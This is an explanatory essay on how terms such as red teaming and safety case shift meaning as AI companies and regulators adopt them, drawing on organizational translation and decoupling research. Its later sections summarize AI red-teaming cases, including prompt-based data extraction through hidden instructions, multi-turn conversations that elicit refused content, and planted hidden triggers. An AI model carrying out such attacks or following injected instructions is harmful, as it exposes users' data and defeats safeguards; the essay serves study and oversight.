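# How AI Safety Terms Change Meaning Between AI Companies and Regulators

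## How organizations edit the ideas they adopt

Red teaming, evaluation, safety case and a handful of similar terms describe how AI companies and governments try to find dangers in AI systems and act on them. Most of these terms came from the armed forces, computer security and engineering. AI companies adapted them, and governments have since adapted the companies' versions. A term can stay the same while the activity it refers to changes.

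"Red team" is a small example. A US government glossary of security terms defines a red team as a group authorized to imitate an adversary and attack an organization's defences. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, defined "AI red-teaming" as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. A statement that a company "did red teaming" could therefore mean that a group attacked the company's defences, or that its AI system was tested for flaws, perhaps with the developers' help.

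Organization researchers have studied for about thirty years how ideas and practices change when an organization adopts them and fits them to its own setting. They call this change translation. Their cases are hospitals, banks, construction firms and government agencies. These researchers did not apply their findings to AI safety terms themselves, so doing so here extends their work.

### Diffusion and translation

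In the older view, ideas spread by diffusion: a consultant or head office pushes an idea, and it moves outward through other organizations. If it arrives weakened, the cause is either the original push or something the idea met along the way. Hultin, Introna and Mähring (2020), in *The decentered translation of management ideas*, identify practical difficulties and deliberate resistance as the usual explanations in the second case. In this view, the idea itself does not change as it spreads.

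The French sociologist Bruno Latour offered a different picture in 1986. Anything that spreads, whether an order, a claim or a product, is in people's hands, and each of them may drop it, modify it, deflect it, betray it, add to it or make it their own. Scheuer (2023) sets out two expectations that follow from this in *Translating evidence-based knowledge objects into practice*. An idea has no momentum, so somebody must supply new energy each time it is passed on, and it will change on the way because people negotiate over it. In *Knowledge Transfer as Translation*, Røvik (2016) treats the power of whoever launched the idea as a result of its spread rather than its cause.

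Latour's colleague Michel Callon supplied the standard case, also in 1986. Researchers were trying to revive scallop fishing in Brittany with cultivation techniques learned in Japan. Freeman (2009), in *What is 'Translation'?*, retells how the scallops became larvae, the larvae became numbers, and the numbers became tables and curves that the researchers could carry into a conference room. People in that room dealt with the scallops' self-appointed spokesmen rather than with the scallops. An AI test score has a similar history. The model's behaviour becomes answers, the answers become marks, and the marks become a percentage on a slide, so whoever produced the score ends up speaking for the model.

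Barbara Czarniawska and Bernward Joerges applied this thinking to organizations in a 1996 essay on how ideas travel. In their account, someone takes a practice out of its original place by turning it into something portable, such as a label or a manual. People elsewhere turn the label or manual back into action, then talk about what they did, and it becomes an idea again. Each conversion emphasizes some properties and discards others. This is how, in Freeman's example, health systems almost everywhere can embrace evidence-based medicine but mean different things by it.

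Research on how organizations edit ideas challenged a 1983 prediction by the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell that organizations adopting the same approved ideas would grow more alike. Much of the work in DiMaggio and Powell's tradition studied large populations of organizations retrospectively and, as Røvik points out, had little data on what happened to an idea after its formal adoption. A count of adopters treats every adoption as the same, even though practices might differ widely between organizations. The same caution applies to any count of AI companies that have a "safety framework", the usual name for a document that sets out which risks a company tracks, the thresholds at which it acts and the safeguards it then applies.

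Organizations edit laws too. Freeman draws on the policy scholars Giandomenico Majone and Aaron Wildavsky, who held that officials change a policy as they carry it out, and that an unfaithful translation into practice may be as good as a faithful one. A difference between the original and the adopted version is therefore normal, and doesn't show whether the adopter did well or badly.

### The editing rules

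In 1996, Kerstin Sahlin-Andersson compared adopters to editors and noticed that they tend to edit in the same ways. She called these patterns editing rules, though adopters may not know they are following them. Rules of context concern what adopters remove, since they have to separate a practice from its original setting before they can use it elsewhere. Rules of formulation concern the practice's name and story, which adopters often dramatize. Rules of logic concern how adopters present the practice as the cause of good results, usually with a clearer link between the two than events at the source justify.

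The two definitions of red teaming differ on all three counts. The organization under attack and the people defending it have dropped out of the context. The name has gained a prefix. And the logic has moved, from improving an organization's defences by showing what a successful attack would do, to finding flaws in a product. (This is a reading of two texts side by side. It does not establish that the order's drafters started from that glossary.)

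In *Middle Managers' Sensemaking and Interorganizational Change Initiation*, Teulier and Rouleau (2013) proposed a fourth set of rules, about re-embedding an idea in the organization that adopts it. They studied middle managers from five large French public works and civil engineering firms who were working out what it would mean to adopt a shared digital mock-up, a technology that stood to reorganize their sector. The managers did roughly what Sahlin-Andersson would have predicted under her three headings. They reframed problems, staged discussions, adjusted the vision, gave the change a rationale, settled on a shared meaning and took account of people who were not present. But they also spoke up for the technology and sold the change to colleagues, which led Teulier and Rouleau to add the re-embedding rules. The addition is sensible, because a practice stripped of its context has no effect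 until somebody inside the adopting organization vouches for it.

### Røvik's rules, modes and conditions

Sahlin-Andersson's rules mostly describe how people talk about an idea. Kjell Arne Røvik, a Norwegian political scientist, was more interested in what happens to its parts, and his four rules are the more useful ones for comparing two versions of a practice:

- Copying: the adopter tries to recreate the source practice as it was.
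- Addition: the adopter puts in elements that the source did not have.
- Omission: the adopter tones down or removes elements.
- Alteration: the adopter takes the source as inspiration and makes something substantially different.

Røvik assigns copying to the reproducing mode, addition and omission to the modifying mode, and alteration to the radical mode. A mode describes what people intend and how they work, though people also fall into one by habit.

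He wanted to give advice as well as describe, so he set out three conditions that decide which rule suits a situation. The first is the translatability of the source practice. It is high when people can write the practice down, when they can see which part produces which effect, and when the practice does not depend on local relationships and culture. Møgster, Selseng and Reime (2023), in *Innovation in Bereavement Care*, used the theory to bring research on drug-related deaths to people who support the bereaved. They explain low translatability with a familiar line about tacit knowledge, "we can know more than we can tell". The second condition is transformability, or how much freedom adopters have to change the practice. The third is how similar the source and adopting settings are.

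The resulting advice is mostly common sense. Copying works better the more explicit, simple and self-contained a practice is, and the case for altering it grows stronger as it becomes more tacit, complex and embedded. Røvik's 2023 book develops this into seventeen hypotheses, which Scheuer (2024) reviews with respect and some doubt in *Kjell Arne Røviks A Translation Theory of Knowledge Transfer*. In AI, a test with published questions and an automatic scoring script is about as translatable as a practice gets, while an experienced attacker's sense of where a system will break is close to the other extreme. A statute that spells out a practice also leaves a company less room to transform it than a voluntary code would.

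Røvik's theory splits every transfer into two stages, and this detail matters more for safety than the theory's hypotheses do. First someone turns a working practice into an abstract description (decontextualization), and then someone else turns the description into a working practice in a new place (contextualization). In Scheuer's summary, the transfer's success depends on whether the description includes the elements that made the practice work at the source. If it omits them, an adopter can follow the description carefully and still end up with a practice that doesn't work.

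### Three hospital departments and one planning system

*Readiness for Change and Good Translations* (Øygarden and Mikkelsen, 2020), the closest study of these rules at work, followed a new system for planning doctors' work from a Norwegian regional health authority into three hospital departments. The researchers held 31 interviews between October 2013 and September 2016 and sat in on meetings in two of the departments. The old system mostly recorded whether a doctor would be present. The new one assigned specific tasks to named doctors further in advance, using a single piece of software meant to replace spreadsheets and paper. The authority wanted to shorten waiting times and end breaches of the maximum wait guaranteed to patients.

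The editing began before any department saw the system. The regional human resources director presented it at a kick-off meeting in each department and added a purpose that was not in the official programme goals, which was to give staff predictable days with time for courses, holidays and breaks. She refused to blame the doctors for the waiting lists, and she said very little about how the software would let her own office monitor their planning in detail and reduce their autonomy somewhat. Øygarden and Mikkelsen call this the strategic translation, which in Røvik's terms consisted of one addition and one well-judged omission.

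Each department then made its own version.

| Part of the system | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task planning in the new software | copied | copied | copied |
| Closing the old planning tools | omitted | copied | copied |
| All shift changes go through the software | omitted | copied | copied |
| Longer planning horizon | omitted | copied | copied |
| Detailed plans four months ahead | omitted | omitted | omitted |
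| Review of who does which tasks | omitted | omitted | copied |
| The department's own additions | none | none | several |
| Researchers' verdict | poor | moderately good | good |

The head of Department 1 had argued for years that the only real problem was too few posts for doctors, and kept arguing this throughout. A small group met, moved the existing plans into the new software and left the old tools running alongside it. Researchers call this kind of gap between formal policy and practice "decoupling". In Department 2, the head and the lead secretary did most of the work. The head decided that the problem was doctors swapping shifts and asking for leave at the last minute, and used the system to impose discipline, with fairly good results.

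Department 3 could not fill its vacant posts because the specialty was scarce all over Scandinavia. It set up a working group of managers, nurses, secretaries, and both senior and junior doctors, which met eight times and reviewed every task the department had to cover. The department then added to the project by merging it with a reorganization of the outpatient clinic, moving one doctor from planning back to clinical work, and giving junior doctors the tasks from which they would learn fastest. It also used the system's data to argue for a new division of work with private providers. Staff reported calmer days, and fewer patients waited longer than the guarantee allowed.

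The amount of editing is a poor guide to how faithful a translation is. The only department that added anything stayed closest to what the regional office had asked for. The other two added nothing, but Department 2 kept most of the system while Department 1 kept little except the software.

Øygarden and Mikkelsen point to readiness for change to explain why the three departments diverged. They break readiness into five beliefs held by staff: that there is a problem, that the proposed change is the right remedy, that they can manage it, that their leaders are committed to it, and that they will benefit from it. All three departments accepted that there was a problem but disagreed about whether the change was the right remedy. Where readiness was high, more people took part, and taking part raised readiness further.

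This is plausible, but three departments are too few to establish it. The researchers drew much of their evidence on both beliefs and outcomes from the same interviews, and they reconstructed some of the beliefs afterwards. Department 3 also differed from the others because it could not hire and could only reorganize. The head of Department 1 may have been right that it needed more doctors. Øygarden and Mikkelsen judged each version against the regional office's goals, and they accept that other goals might have produced a different ranking.

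A related case shows how much a final document can leave out. *Implementing New Practice* (2021) follows an eight-person group in a Norwegian health trust that met sixteen times between September 2014 and January 2015 to develop a similar planning model. Administrators wanted to forecast activity from statistics. The doctors objected that each consultation is different and that experience often matters as much as figures. The steering committee then moved the deadline up by a month and asked for something simpler. The group's report was a list of steps close to what top management had originally wanted, and it omitted the doctors' objections. Anyone who read only the report would call this straightforward copying. Researchers who rely on published policies for evidence about an AI practice could make the same mistake.

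### Where the research is weak

Researchers have repeatedly documented that ideas change as they travel, but the largest gap in their work, and the one that matters most here, is that they have seldom measured whether the changed version was any good. Øygarden and Mikkelsen acknowledge this gap, but their own study, which set out to fill it, did not compare waiting times before and after. A study of "lean" management (a method for cutting wasted steps out of work) has a related problem. Andersen and Røvik (2015), in *Lost in translation*, asked managers, internal consultants and staff at one Norwegian hospital what had made lean projects succeed. Managers favored the role of management, the consultants ranked their own role first, and the staff thought the make-up of the project group mattered more than either. This is good evidence that three versions of lean coexisted at the hospital despite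 standardized routines meant to prevent that, but much weaker evidence about which version helped patients.

The difficulty is worse for AI safety. A hospital can at least count late appointments, but a practice meant to prevent rare disasters may look successful for years whether or not it works. Judging a translation then means looking at five features of the practice itself: what is examined, who examines it and how independent they are, what counts as "good enough", what happens after a bad result, and what outsiders can see.

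Critics within the field raise other objections. Hultin and colleagues studied lean at the Swedish Migration Board and concluded that translation researchers give too much credit to people who set out to change things, when much of the change comes from everyday work that nobody directs. Scheuer doubts that any translator could know both settings well enough to choose the right rule in advance, and suspects that people learn it along the way. He also wonders whether Røvik has produced a theory or just a new vocabulary. A vocabulary is enough for comparing documents, as long as nobody expects it to predict anything. Freeman warns that scholars have stretched "translation" to cover too much. If every change counts as translation, the word no longer distinguishes a sensible adaptation from one that removes the substance of the idea.

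### Who passes AI safety terms to whom

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, so the set changes with every major release. Legislators need a more stable definition and have based theirs on the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act uses a different term and a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk".

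Most of the terms acquire their AI meanings at the companies that build the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies hold the models, run the first tests and write the safety frameworks. Outside evaluators include METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for signs that models deceive the people overseeing them. Evaluators generally need a company's cooperation to test a model before its release. They also supply ideas. METR, then called ARC Evals, led the work on the concept behind Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

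Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models and publishes research. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the federal standards agency NIST and works with companies through voluntary agreements. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025. Neither can order a company to do anything, but people often call them regulators, and in a broad sense they are.

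The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for those rules, while companies, academics and campaign groups commented on successive versions. In the United States, state legislatures have moved ahead of Congress, with SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Lawmakers in both states borrowed from documents AI companies had already published, and the companies lobbied over the wording of the laws they would have to follow.

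## Telling a faithful adaptation from an empty one

Some adopters get more out of a practice than its originator did. Motorola invented Six Sigma, a method for reducing defects, but General Electric had far more success with it. *Made to Fit* (Ansari, Fiss and Zajac, 2010) attributes this partly to how well Six Sigma suited the systems GE had already built for managing quality and staff performance.

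Sixteen hospitals adopted the same new technology for heart surgery, with very different results. *Variations in practice adoption* (Gondo and Amis, 2013) draws on an earlier study of these hospitals to explain why. Staff at the more successful hospitals saw that people in the operating room would have to communicate differently, while staff at the others never questioned the usual hierarchy because they didn't notice that it was in the way. An auditor who checked only whether each hospital had the technology would have passed all sixteen.

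Evaluators of a school reform in Benin faced the same problem. IDinsight's *Fidelity to design vs fidelity to best practice* distinguishes whether teachers use the new method from whether they teach effectively. An evaluation that checks only lesson structure, materials and completed training can report success and miss why pupils have learned less than hoped. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and accept too much change. Kemp (2016), in *Adaptation and Fidelity*, warns that unplanned changes can move a programme away from the elements that produce its results, so it matters which elements changed.

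### Adopting a practice for its appearance

Some organizations adopt a practice without needing it to work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt many policies, offices and procedures because other people expect a proper organization to have them. Doing so brings legitimacy, which brings money, support and protection from blame. No Smoking signs protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence "regardless of their enforcement". An economic forecast that nobody reads or believes can still reassure investors and give managers a defense if the plan fails.

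When an official procedure gets in the way of the work, an organization can keep the procedure on paper while daily work departs from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave the details to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Because inspection might expose the gap, they keep it rare or make it ceremonial. Accrediting agencies and government departments often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, since this keeps the relationship steadier than checking would.

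Meyer and Rowan expected this mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools and research units, and much less in factories whose customers can inspect the product. The argument extends easily to AI, because customers can tell whether a model writes good code but not whether its developer's tests would have caught a rare and dangerous ability.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, split decoupling into two gaps, one of which is the familiar gap between policy and practice. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, studied large American corporations that adopted share buyback programs at a time when outsiders wanted proof that someone was keeping managers in check. Some companies carried the programs out, and others left them largely symbolic.

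The other gap is between means and ends, where people carry out the policy but its connection to the goal is weak or unknown. Bromley and Powell consider this now the more common and more consequential gap, because outside pressure pushes organizations to do what their policies promise. They expect it to make internal structures ever more complicated, keep organizations in permanent reform and divert resources from their main goals.

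An AI company that promised a test and skipped it would have a gap between policy and practice. If it ran every promised test but none of them could detect the danger, the gap would be between means and ends. The second is much harder to see from outside, because the company has kept its word. (Safety engineers have a related complaint about "paper safety".)

Neither gap proves bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies. They found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons, sometimes without anyone intending to. Gondo and Amis describe how this can happen when people are sure that a practice is right, because they may never ask what else would have to change for it to work.

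### How employers' procedures came to define compliance

Meyer and Rowan also noticed that powerful organizations try to get their own procedures accepted as rules for everyone. Car makers, for instance, try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how organizations can shape a law without much lobbying when the law is vague and they have to decide what compliance looks like. She called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organizations it regulates.

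Her main case was American employment law. The civil rights statutes banned discrimination but did not require any particular procedure. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which spread until they looked like what any responsible employer would have. Lawyers told their clients that such procedures offered protection, then made the same argument in court, and judges eventually accepted it. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of these procedures that an employer had not discriminated.

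Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, asked whether judges' deference to employers' procedures affected who won. They used a random sample of 1,024 federal district and appeals court opinions from 1965 to 1999, coded by trained law students. A judge "deferred" if he or she treated a procedure as evidence of fairness without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. In one case, an appeals court faulted a dismissed worker for not using the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him that doing so would be "useless".

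In the district courts, deference appeared in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. According to the study's statistical model, each procedure that a judge accepted without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. A procedure that the judge had examined and found adequate cut them by about 70 percent, so unexamined procedures helped employers nearly as much.

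The link was stronger among liberal judges, and it held when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that judges hostile to employees were looking for excuses. Still, readers can't tell from a written opinion whether the procedure persuaded the judge or was cited to justify a decision already made. Krieger and colleagues reply that the effect on employers is the same either way, because employers learn from each such ruling that a weak procedure will protect them. That is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't show that the procedures changed the verdicts.

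Some procedures had an effect. Krieger and colleagues cite research that found the number of women and minority managers increased where employers had agreed to hiring and promotion targets and the government held them to account. Diversity training and networking programs did little.

Edelman's theory concerns judges who interpreted vague statutes over several decades. With AI, company documents entered the process earlier, while legislators were still drafting. The parallel is therefore loose, but there is a similar risk that a regulator will come to accept a company's safety document as compliance just because the document exists.

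### The case for symbolic adoption

Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse. They argued that keeping rules and work apart reduces disputes and lets an organization win support from people who want different things. They also thought that publicly endorsing a policy often leads staff to work informally to keep things running, and that the confidence this creates is "in no way fraudulent".

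Total quality management, a popular program of customer focus, continuous improvement and teamwork, offers some evidence that a practice can recover from a symbolic phase. Ansari and colleagues cite research in which it began as a technical method, became something firms adopted for show, and moved back towards its technical foundations in the mid and late 1990s. But this history covers a whole field, and the same pattern would appear if the firms that had adopted the program for show lost interest.

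In *Translating to Maintain Existing Practices*, Waldorff and Madsen (2023) followed a Danish hospital from 2016 to 2018 as it took up "value-based healthcare", which judges care by the health outcomes that matter to patients, divided by cost. Directors and staff kept most of their existing practices but changed a few where they agreed that the change was worthwhile and thought they had the leverage to make it. Calling the hospital's adoption as a whole either "real" or "symbolic" would therefore have been partly wrong.

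A formal policy may also record work that people already do. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, found that American police agencies were more likely to write policies on community policing when they practiced it more often. The connection was weaker at agencies under competing pressures.

One defence of vague terms is that people can agree on a word first and settle its meaning later. Gill, McGivern and colleagues, in *Negotiating imitation*, studied management consultants and their clients at a Portuguese energy utility and in Britain's National Health Service. The two sides bargained over the problem, the solution and how to carry it out, and the imported practice changed as they compromised. They rarely argued about the benchmarking that came with it, so the benchmarking changed little.

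However, Gondo and Amis argue that language that makes a practice easy to accept also discourages the reflection people need to implement it. Their argument is theoretical rather than based on measurement, but it seems right for a term like "red teaming". A government and a company can quickly agree to support red teaming if nobody asks who will do it or what happens afterwards. The agreement is worth something if somebody later has the authority to ask those questions.

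### How true and how thorough

Ansari and colleagues separate fidelity from extensiveness, which the word "faithful" tends to conflate. Fidelity is how closely the adopted practice resembles the earlier version in kind, and extensiveness is how fully the adopter implements it.

| | Limited implementation | Far-reaching implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the earlier version | low-dosage | full and true |
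| Far from the earlier version | distant | tailored |

Total quality management was supposed to raise quality and lower costs together. A firm that pursued both aims in only one small division would have a low-dosage version, while a firm that just cut costs everywhere and called it total quality management would have a tailored one. In the Norwegian planning project, the department that installed the software and changed little else comes closest to low-dosage.

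Ansari and colleagues measure fidelity mainly against the previous version, with the original as a further benchmark. The choice of benchmark matters when a practice is adapted more than once. A law may closely follow a company's version of red teaming, which may itself have little in common with the military's. Each version therefore needs to be compared with both the one before it and the original.

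Neither dimension measures quality, and Ansari and colleagues chose the word "fidelity" partly because it does not imply that the original was best. A tailored version may be an improvement, but readers can judge this only if they know what the practice was for.

### The safety-relevant core and the five features

The purpose of a safety practice is to find dangers and act on them, so its safety-relevant core is the set of features it needs to find a danger or change a decision. The five features listed earlier help to identify that core. Their use as a checklist is this reference's own idea, though it draws on the research above.

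That research suggests why each feature belongs there. The Benin evaluators could have examined either completed lessons or effective teaching, and the results would have differed. The organizations Meyer and Rowan described had good reason to keep independent inspectors away. Without a standard, any result can pass. The hiring targets worked where someone held employers to them. Outsiders who see only a policy have to trust that it is followed in practice.

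Each feature gets one of five marks: kept, strengthened, weakened, lost or unclear. Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because losing even one feature can stop a practice from working.

A workplace complaint procedure shows how the scoring works. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a 2000 case described by Krieger and colleagues, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer pointed to its anti-harassment policy and complaint procedure. The source version is the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against workplace harassment. That guidance called for a way to complain without going through the harasser and a guarantee against retaliation.

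| Feature | The employer's procedure | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| What is examined | Harassment complaints, but she and several coworkers were too afraid to file one | weakened |
| Who examines it | The employee's immediate supervisor, in this case the alleged harasser | lost |
| What counts as good enough | The dispute was not about which conduct the employer would treat as harassment | unclear |
| What follows from a bad result | No guarantee that the person complaining would escape retaliation | weakened |
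| What outsiders can see | The written policy; the fear of using it emerged from her testimony | unclear |

The procedure might still have dealt with harassment between colleagues. But it lacked an essential element for handling harassment by a supervisor, because the complaint went first to the accused supervisor. Røvik would classify both changes as omissions, and adding a sentence or two could have fixed each one. The judge acknowledged the defects but still ruled for the employer, saying that "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do".

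### What the checklist can miss

Documents show wording much more readily than practice. A reader could find the flaw in the complaint procedure from its text, but could not learn from it that employees were afraid. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, asked the leaders of 200 non-profits around San Francisco whether they produced a strategic plan. Ninety-three had one or were writing their first, and the documents they called strategic plans varied widely. Documents can also understate practice, because an organization may do careful work that it never writes down. When only documents are available, "unclear" will often be the right mark.

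The checklist also gives more weight to formal arrangements than to skill. It would have worked poorly for the sixteen hospitals, because the difference there was in how surgeons and nurses talked to each other. A practice can also keep all five features and still fail if the examiners are looking for the wrong danger.

People will disagree about the core. The EEOC thought a complaint procedure needed a way to bypass the harasser, but a federal judge thought the employer could do without one. If an AI company sees red teaming as a way to find flaws it can fix before release, independence is optional. Someone who wants red teaming to inform the decision whether to release at all will rank independence near the top. Anyone scoring a practice therefore has to state the purpose they assume. Krieger and colleagues' most subjective category was cases in which a judge called a procedure adequate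 while reciting facts that showed otherwise. They required two coders to agree independently on these cases, then reran the analysis without them. Reviewers should test a verdict on an AI practice in a similar way, by dropping the most disputed mark and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

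## Red teaming: from testing an organization to probing a model

### Challenging the plan

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the color in "red team" to this game. During the Cold War, analysts at the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

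By 2003, red teams did much more than play the enemy. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by a Pentagon advisory panel called the Defense Science Board, describes them as teams that an organization sets up "to challenge aspects of that very enterprise's plans, programs, assumptions, etc." Some imitated an adversary, some acted as devil's advocates, and some were experienced people whose judgment did not depend on the organization's usual processes. In 1998, a devil's advocate team chaired by Donald Rumsfeld examined the same data on foreign ballistic missiles as the intelligence agencies, without staging any attack, and came to different conclusions about the threat.

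The board accepted red team members from inside or outside the organization and cared more about whom they reported to. A red team needed independence from the program it was challenging and "top cover", meaning senior leaders who would protect it and take its findings seriously. One of the board's best examples was a Navy team that had looked since the early 1970s for ways an enemy could threaten American missile submarines. The team knew the submarine program in detail and was free to criticize it. It answered to a senior official outside the program's management who could order corrections.

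Outsiders saw almost none of this. The board wanted teams to keep their findings confidential, because leaders would stop trusting a team that leaked.

Few military red teams met this standard. The board's chairman called their record "mixed at best", and members who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear objective. In 2012, the Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* warned that joint doctrine might soon describe red teaming mainly as a way to imitate an operating environment, which would end independent teams. The doctrine turned out to be broader. A 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff note, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists in *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, recommended using red teams to "challenge assumptions" and "mitigate groupthink". But the Army closed its red team school in 2021 without naming a successor, according to the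 defense website War on the Rocks. Comparing AI red teaming with the military original therefore holds it to an ideal that the military itself often missed.

### Breaking into the organization

The National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to test the security of classified computer systems. NIST's glossary defines a red team as a group that works to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities against an enterprise's security posture". Security specialists kept the military practice of imitating an enemy but left out the devil's advocates and independent advisers. They also narrowed the team's focus from an organization's plans to its defences.

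They gave the defenders a much larger part, though. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes a blue team that has to defend against real or simulated attacks "over a significant period of time" and in realistic working conditions. Majumdar and colleagues say the attackers in a full exercise may scan for weak points, send staff fake emails, try to get into the building, and move from one machine to the next once inside. The exercise tests whether anyone notices and how they respond. Suppose a red team gets in through a software flaw and stays for three weeks without setting off an alarm. The flaw may take only an afternoon to fix, but the organization has also learned that its monitoring can miss an intruder for weeks.

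This exercise was narrower than the Pentagon's, and its result was clearer, because people usually agree on whether the attackers reached the payroll database but can argue for a long time about whether a war plan rests on a bad assumption.

### From the organization to the model

AI companies took the term from computer security. Majumdar and colleagues write that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew it unless they had worked in the military or in security. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, later defined red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Four companies supplied examples:

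- Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for another, a chatbot version of its Gopher model, and used a third to score the replies. The method produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive answers.
- OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to probe GPT-4. It ended up with 41, from fields including chemistry, law and nuclear risk.
- Microsoft had more than 20 of its own specialists explore GPT-4 without added safeguards. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the product built on it, in weekly rounds.
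- Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months in 2023 with biosecurity experts. It taught them how to get around its models' safeguards and asked them to find out whether a model could help someone cause harm with biology.

The Forum's definition allows for attacks on data and infrastructure, but in all four examples the testers were studying what a model or chatbot would produce, not whether a company's staff would notice an intruder. The testers were colleagues, invited experts or, at Google DeepMind, another model. Røvik would call this alteration, because the companies kept the name and the habit of thinking like an attacker but built a different test.

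CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, noticed the change in meaning in 2023. That August, the White House co-hosted a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON in which thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. Tasks included getting a model to give a wrong answer to a math problem and to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET observed that typing clever prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to security red teaming, and that it misses dangers such as model theft. It also found that some companies took a wider view. Google's red team tried to copy models and plant hidden triggers in them, and NVIDIA's looked at the whole development process and rehearsed failures in tabletop exercises.

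### What AI red teamers do

Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, has stayed fairly close to the security tradition. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations up to October 2024. The team starts with a possible real-world harm and works backwards to how someone could cause it. In one operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions, hid instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. In another, they found a flaw that questioning the model would not have revealed. A video-processing application relied on an outdated component, which let a malicious file reach internal resources.

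The team also imitates people with no hostile intent, which soldiers and security specialists had not needed to do. Its members have posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot responds. They have also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender, running each prompt 50 times and recording the results by hand.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming differs from running a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, because a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. They use automated tools heavily but want people to choose the risks and judge specialized material. The red team finds risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. But the paper is a company's account of its own team, and it gives no figures on how often a finding delayed or stopped a release.

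Interviews show the pressures on such a team more clearly. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. Eleven described red teaming that started only after the software was built, and four described it starting just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive rework. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss was already hinting that the red team should let the blue team win.

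Another tester's team got into a weather forecasting system through a back door and paused the sensors that fed it. When the team made up reports of weather disasters, managers first thought the material might make good social media promotion. Later the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop, although it had shown that the defenders had no way to fix the problem. Unlike the Navy's submarine team, these testers apparently had no official outside the program to turn to.

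Several teams also had little standing. One government project set six junior red teamers against 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some testers worked from lists, including an outside expert working on a government chatbot who received four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said regulators were unlikely to single her company out as long as it was only "the second least" compliant. Ren and colleagues connect this to the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

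The study has limits. Its participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had under a year's experience, and the researchers found some of them through other participants. The keyword lists also reflect China's controls on online content. The pressure to go easy on the defenders is less likely to be a local problem, because any company that tests a nearly finished product has the same reason to dislike bad news. But 17 interviews in one country can't show how common that pressure is elsewhere.

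Many AI red teamers use public datasets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers instead of writing their own attacks. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused such datasets. Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search problem, in which the task is to efficiently find many different prompts that make the model misbehave. The other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts, although some participants pointed out that a model may refuse a direct question about bomb-making and answer it after a longer conversation that hides the purpose. None of the participants had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

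Alvarado Garcia and colleagues show how a dataset's definition of harm passes to the researchers who reuse it. Someone draws up categories of harm and writes prompts for each. Other researchers take a sample of the prompts, use it to develop a new attack, and rely on another model to judge the answers. At each stage, they tend to accept the categories they were given. Sometimes they notice problems. One participant removed 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with their labels, and another found that a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same few in different words.

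The researchers looked for text datasets and excluded work on security exploits, so their study can't show that AI red teamers in general ignore security. Fifteen participants were PhD students and only three came from industry. The study is better evidence about the materials testers share than about what happens inside AI companies.

### What English-language tests miss

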